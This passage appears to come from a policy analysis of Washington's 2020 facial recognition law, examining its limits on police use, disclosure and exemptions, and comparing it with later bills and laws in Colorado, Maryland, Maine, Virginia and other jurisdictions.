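The enacted law lets police seek a surveillance warrant for a minor crime and run a single search of an old photograph for any crime without going to a judge. In their official announcement, Washington Senate Democrats described a stricter rule that limited facial recognition to gathering evidence of a "serious criminal offense" under a search warrant.

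### A match and a witness

Police may not use a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause, the reasonable grounds they need to arrest someone. They may combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence, but the law does not specify how strong that evidence must be or whether it must be independent of the match.

*Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a 2025 review, reports that Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a suspect in a theft. Officers handcuffed him on his front lawn in front of his wife and daughters. The case shows why it matters that Washington's law does not limit police use of facial recognition to serious crimes.

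A ban on relying on a match alone might prevent some arrests like this, but police can easily comply by showing the match to a witness. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports that in many known wrongful arrests, the only apparent evidence was a witness picking the search result from a photo lineup. One example is the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, also in Detroit.

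A witness who picks the software's match out of a lineup adds little evidence. The software has searched a large gallery for the face most similar to the one in the picture. If the real offender isn't in the gallery, it may return an innocent lookalike, whom police then place beside people who look less like the offender. The same resemblance that misled the software can then mislead the witness. Larger galleries make the problem worse because they are more likely to contain a very close lookalike, and some commercial galleries now hold more than 70 billion images.

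As written, Washington's rule allows an arrest based on a facial recognition match and a lineup identification. A judge could still find that evidence too weak, but only if someone explains that the suspect was in the lineup because of the match. Phone records, stolen goods or a witness who already knew the suspect would be much better support, since none of them depends on which face the software selected.

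The law also restricts the images police may put into the system. They may not search with a sketch or another "manually produced image", because the result would depend on a witness's memory and an artist's skill. Nor may they substantively alter a photograph in a way that conflicts with the vendor's intended use. The vendor therefore decides how much editing is acceptable, including whether police may brighten a dark picture or fill in a hidden part of the face.

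### What defendants and the public learn

An agency that has used facial recognition on a criminal defendant must disclose this "in a timely manner prior to trial". This is the law's only requirement to notify an individual. It could matter a great deal in a case that depends on a lineup, because a defence lawyer who knows about the search can ask how the software ranked the defendant and who else was on the list.

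But the law does not expressly require the agency to hand over the candidate list, the similarity scores or the original picture. Many defendants plead guilty without a trial, so disclosure that is timely for trial may come too late for them. Someone whom police question or arrest but never charge may never learn that police used facial recognition.

Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.070* (2020) requires yearly reports meant to inform the public about surveillance. Each January, judges who dealt with surveillance warrants must tell the state's court administrator whether they granted, changed or refused each one. They must also report which agency applied, how long the surveillance lasted and what kinds of public places it covered. Agencies that applied for warrants must send their council or other legislative authority a summary of the demographics of the people named, without identifying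 them.

These reports could show whether police were aiming surveillance mostly at one group. But they leave out emergency surveillance without a warrant and court orders for missing people. They also leave out single searches of old photographs, which are probably the most common police use. The section does not require the court administrator to publish anything.

### Federal partnerships, airports and driving licences

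Federally required systems and systems for checking travellers are exempt from the human review and police rules as well as the reporting rules. The travel exemption is fairly narrow and would not cover police who used airport cameras to look for suspects.

Because of the Department of Licensing's exemption, a driver whom its system wrongly flags for holding a second licence also cannot rely on this law's human review clause, although the licensing statute has its own notice and security requirements. The exemption does not appear to cover police who search licence photographs for a criminal case.

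Another exemption, for work "undertaken through partnership with a federal agency to fulfill a congressional mandate", is much harder to interpret. The law does not define a partnership or a congressional mandate, and the clause does not fit grammatically with the rest of its sentence. The exemption could now matter because of a federal plan to give local police facial recognition for immigration enforcement.

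*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported the plan on 5 June 2026, based on an internal DHS document. According to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), the app lets a local officer scan the face of someone they have stopped and compares it with more than 250 million government records. The officer then receives either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years and acknowledges in the document that they may include photographs of US citizens.

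The likely users are police departments that have agreed to help ICE under section 287(g) of federal immigration law. In *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies*, Ramm (2026) counted 2,067 agencies in the part of the programme that lets local officers make immigration arrests during ordinary duties, as of 1 December 2026. Ramm found no record of how many agencies had received the app, if any, and no report of a local officer using it.

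A Washington police department that used the app could plausibly claim the exemption. It would be working with a federal agency, and it could argue that Congress has mandated the enforcement of immigration law. The counterargument is that section 287(g) allows these agreements but does not require local police to join, so the department would be using the app by choice. A court could reasonably accept either argument. Washington also limits local involvement in immigration enforcement under its 2019 Keep Washington Working Act, which may keep the state's police out of the programme altogether.

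Without the exemption, scanning the face of someone stopped on the street to identify them would probably count as real-time identification, so the officer would need a warrant or an emergency. The officer also could not choose whom to scan based on perceived citizenship or immigration status, which would rule out much of what the app is for. However, the scan might not count as identification under the law, which defines the term as matching a person to someone whose identity is known to "the state or local government agency", because the records the app searches belong to the federal government.

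With the exemption, none of those limits or the rules on human review, training and accountability reports would apply to the department. Its only duty would be to report its use of the app to the city or county council. The law sets no deadline for that report and does not require it to include the number of scans or what happened to the people scanned.

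## What other states copied, changed or rejected

Microsoft hoped that other states would follow Washington's law, and several later bills and laws resemble it. Legislators may have copied Washington's text, worked from an older document that Washington's drafters also used, or independently written a similar rule for a similar problem. The best evidence of copying is a shared detail that two drafters would be unlikely to invent separately, such as a mistake, or a clause that Washington's legislature added late.

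### The bills of early 2020

Legislators in four other states introduced bills in early 2020 with nearly identical language on human review, but none became law. Quartz reported that Microsoft lobbied for the bills.

| Bill | Introduced | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland SB 476 | 29 January | Senate Finance Committee hearing, 11 March |
| South Dakota SB 185 | 6 February | Sponsor withdrew it, 19 February |
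| Idaho H 492 | 11 February | House sent it to committee, 12 February |
| California AB 2261 | 14 February | Assembly Appropriations Committee held it, 3 June |

Quartz described these bills as copies of Washington's. All four appeared before Washington's legislature had finished writing its law, so they cannot be copies of the enacted version. They could have copied the bill Senator Nguyen introduced in January, but it seems more likely that they and Nguyen's bill drew on the same earlier draft.

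Idaho's *House Bill No. 492* (2020) defines meaningful human review as "review or oversight" by trained people with "authority to alter the decision under review", which matches Washington's definition. South Dakota's *Senate Bill 185* (2020) and Maryland's *Facial Recognition Privacy Protection Act* (2020) define it in almost the same words. All three also require vendors to provide an interface for outside tests, using wording from the 2018 essay by Microsoft's president.

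However, these three bills combined the rules for government and for business, which Washington's sponsors had put in separate bills. A shop would have had to post a notice and get consent before adding a customer's face to its gallery, unless it reasonably suspected the person of a crime such as shoplifting. Only the attorney general could have enforced the rules for companies, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one. The bills do not name the author of their common text. Microsoft is the obvious candidate, but its lobbying and the match with its president's essay do not prove that it wrote the text.

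Some of the bills would also have prevented stricter local rules. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2020), SB 476 would have overridden any local law on the use of facial recognition. Idaho's bill also had a preemption section. Under a clause like Maryland's, cities and counties could not have passed the bans that some in Washington later adopted.

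The failure of these bills is weak evidence that legislators rejected the design. In Maryland, two Microsoft representatives registered in favour of SB 476 and the Security Industry Association registered against it (Maryland General Assembly, *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup*, 2020). A hearing on the House version was cancelled on 14 March (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*, 2020), and the legislature adjourned early four days later because of the pandemic. Maryland did enact a much narrower rule that year, which bars employers from using certain facial recognition services in a job interview unless the applicant signs a waiver (Maryland General Assembly, 2020).

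California's bill met more substantive opposition, although it was stricter than the others. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2261 (Chau)* (2020), a company would have needed probable cause that a person had committed a serious crime before enrolling their face without consent. In *Prevent Expansion of Facial Recognition Tech (Oppose AB 2261)*, the ACLU of Southern California objected that companies could use face scans to deny people jobs and health care, and could sell police software they knew was racially biased. The ACLU of Washington had made much the same argument against the human review clause in Washington's law.

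### Colorado's version

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 22-113* (2022), which the governor signed on 8 June 2022, is the clearest case of copying. It contains clauses that Washington's legislators added to their bill during its passage and that the Idaho and South Dakota bills lack, such as the notice of intent and the listing of civil rights among the consequential decisions that need human review. It also has Washington's clause on error rates above one percent, which is missing from the other two bills.

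Washington's and Colorado's laws contain the same drafting mistake. Idaho's bill has the correct wording, under which an agency would explain "what decision or decisions it will be used to make or support", where "it" is the software. Washington's enacted text garbles this phrase, so that the decisions support the software. Colorado's law has the same error in the phrase "what decision will be used to make or support the facial recognition service". Colorado's drafters must have worked from Washington's final text, or from another bill that copied it.

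A comparison of the main clauses shows that they did not copy everything. The Colorado column draws on the bill and its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022).

| Matter | Washington, 2020 | Colorado, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent | Agency files it; no approval | Same |
| Accountability report | Three public meetings, publication 90 days before use, update every two years | Same |
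| Error rates above one percent | Report explains how the agency will address them | Same |
| Field testing | Before use in consequential decisions | Same |
| Human review | By a trained person who can alter the decision | Same |
| Systems already in use | No report until the contract is renewed or extended | Report required before "continuing to use" them |
| Tracing a known person through old recordings | Counts as ongoing surveillance | Does not count; the definition covers only real time |
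| Live identification and tracking | Warrant or court order, except in an emergency | Warrant or court order, but also probable cause or a need to develop leads |
| Task force | Governor vetoed it | Created, with 15 members |

The rule on existing systems is an improvement because a Colorado police department could not avoid the report by pointing to an old contract, as a Washington department can. The rule was still in the state code in 2025 (Colorado Revised Statutes, *Notice of intent to use facial recognition service*). Colorado also barred public schools from signing new contracts for facial recognition until July 2025, with an exception for ordinary consumer products.

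Colorado's rules on surveillance are much weaker than Washington's. The official summary lists a warrant, probable cause and the need to develop leads as alternatives, which suggests that any one of them is enough. If that reading is right, an officer who needs leads can scan live street cameras without asking a judge, which would remove most of the force of Washington's strictest limit on police. Colorado also defines ongoing surveillance as tracking in real time, so police could trace a known suspect through a month of old footage without meeting any of these conditions.

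Colorado also kept several gaps in Washington's law, including the ambiguity over how to count errors under the one percent clause, the lack of a council vote, and the unclear exemption for federal partnerships.

Support for Colorado's bill differed from support for Washington's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB22-113* (2022) covers an April House hearing at which the face search company Clearview AI and the Security Industry Association opposed the bill. The Colorado Information Sharing Consortium, which later briefed the task force on police use of the technology, supported it. The record lists no Microsoft witness, so a bill close to Microsoft's proposals could win votes without the company speaking for it at every stage.

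### The task force that Washington did not get

Colorado's law created a task force like the one Washington's governor had vetoed and gave it some of the same questions, including threats to civil liberties, effects on vulnerable communities, and how to encourage the technology's development while preventing abuse. The task force had to find out how widely agencies were using facial recognition, recommend what the law should allow, and meet at least every four months.

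The task force achieved little in its first year. The Task Force for the Consideration of Facial Recognition Services (2023) delivered its first annual report on 19 December, more than two months late. It had met three times, with gaps of more than five months and more than seven months between meetings, and had made "no findings, recommendations, or legislative proposals". The report does not estimate how many agencies used the technology. The seats for a criminal defence lawyer and an expert on facial recognition law were vacant. The Security Industry Association's Jake Parker, who had testified against the bill, was a member.

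At its last meeting, the task force discussed deepfakes and ChatGPT. Under the 2022 law, the task force was to consider whether its remit should expand to other forms of artificial intelligence. Legislators soon decided this themselves, when the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) replaced the task force with a 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Facial recognition and other biometric technology became the last of ten topics, and unlike the old task force, the new one had no specific duty to review the 2022 rules.

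Colorado's task force was legally required to report every year, but its first report did not assess the law. A task force can examine whether a law works only if it meets, collects evidence and has members who want an answer. The loss of Washington's task force therefore seems to have mattered less than its supporters thought.

### Human review in general AI laws

In May 2024 Colorado enacted a broad AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, covering automated systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. The act required that people be able to appeal unfavourable decisions, with human review if technically feasible, but did not define human review. Legislators postponed the act and then replaced it before its main duties began. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

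The definition of human review in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is much more demanding than Washington's. The reviewer needs training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, must not "default to the system output", and must have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. A landlord's employee reviewing a rejected rental application would have to look at the applicant's records, while under Washington's definition it might be enough to click to confirm the computer's score.

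But fewer people will get this review than in Washington, where the duty applies whether or not anyone complains. In Colorado, a person must first suffer an adverse outcome and then ask for a review, and the company has to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, and those rules may determine how useful the right is. The act also does not prevent a company from choosing the employee who made the original decision as the reviewer.

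Colorado will require companies to tell people when they use an automated system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, to explain the system's role and the person's rights. Washington's law requires no such notice.

The 2026 act may still not help the woman described earlier, whose face the software failed to match to her identity card. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes some fraud-prevention activities, including identity verification. The act also leaves criminal justice off its list of covered areas, although Washington's law and Colorado's 2022 law both include it. From January, Colorado will therefore have two definitions of "meaningful human review". Police use of facial recognition, including for arrests, will stay under the older, weaker one, which Colorado Revised Statutes' *Use of facial recognition service* applies in a single sentence.

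Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's 2026 act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can take it to court. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering employers, lenders and landlords, but it is more than Washington provided for its facial recognition law, which has no enforcer. The attorney general must tell legislators each January, starting in 2028, how many cases the office has brought, though that duty expires in 2030.

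California's privacy agency completed rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Washington makes human review a condition for using facial recognition, whereas California exempts businesses with enough human involvement from its rules on automated decisions. This exemption gives businesses a reason to overstate how carefully their staff check the results.

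### How much came from Washington

The evidence linking Washington's law to Colorado's 2026 act is weak. Both use the term "meaningful human review" and require training and authority, but the rest of the wording differs. Representative Jennifer Bacon was a lead sponsor of both Colorado's 2022 facial recognition law and the 2026 act, and other legislators also supported both. They knew the earlier definition and may have meant to improve on it, but their support for both bills does not prove that.

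The main ideas also have an older source. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In guidance that year, months before Microsoft's essay and two years before Washington's law, European regulators explained that human oversight must be meaningful and that the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

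Similar language reached American privacy laws by other routes. Virginia and Colorado both passed privacy acts in 2021 that refer to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" and list areas such as housing, insurance and employment. A later AI law with such a list could have taken it from any of these laws. Colorado's 2026 act is therefore best described as resembling Washington's law rather than copying it, and both probably derive from European data protection law.

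Explicit references to Washington's law as a model are scarce after 2020. In April 2020, the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* that other states were expected to follow Washington. The summary of Colorado's April 2022 hearing does not mention Washington, even though the bill copied the text of Washington's law. Neither does the Colorado task force's report, although it describes a presentation on facial recognition laws in other states. Ben Green's 2021 study discusses Washington's law, but as one of many examples of a flawed approach to human oversight.

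### Bans and stricter designs

One of the clearest rejections came from within Washington. On 1 June 2021, the council of King County, which includes Seattle and has about 2.3 million people, voted 9–0 to ban facial recognition in county government. According to Kent Reporter's *King County Council approves facial recognition technology ban*, the only exception was for complying with a federal law on missing children. The vote came one month before the state law took effect, so the council did not wait to see whether the state's reports and meetings worked.

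Kirkland, a King County city whose police had experimented with the technology, passed its own ban in 2022. City of Kirkland's *Public Safety Technology* (2022) forbids the city to obtain, possess or use facial recognition, or to have someone else use it for the city. Staff may still unlock their own phones with their faces, blur faces in recordings before release, and use face scans to control entry to secure areas. The city may also own software that includes facial recognition if nobody deliberately uses that feature. This last exception is practical because many video products now include facial recognition, but it is as hard for outsiders to check as Spokane County's purchase. An employee who breaks the ban may face discipline.

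Three other states chose designs that address particular weaknesses in Washington's law:

- Maine's 2021 law starts from a ban. Police may request a search only when investigating a serious crime, and must have probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in the image committed it. They have to go through another agency, such as the state's motor vehicle bureau, and cannot run their own system. In Washington, a detective can search an old photograph for any crime, however minor.
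- Virginia first barred local police from using the technology without specific permission from the legislature, then allowed listed uses in 2022. The software must correctly identify at least 98% of true matches in a federal laboratory test and perform similarly across demographic groups. Washington sets no passing score. Virginia's figure does not by itself limit false matches, though, because a system could find nearly every true match and still return many wrong faces.
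- Maryland's 2024 law limits police searches to listed crimes and requires additional, independently obtained evidence before a match can support probable cause. Washington requires other evidence too, but does not say that it must be independent.

The word "independently" in Maryland's statute matters most for photo lineups. A defence lawyer can cite it to argue that a witness who picks the software's match out of a lineup does not provide independent evidence, though a court might disagree. In 2020, Maryland's legislators considered a bill with much of Washington's language. The rule they passed in 2024 deals more directly with how wrongful arrests have happened.
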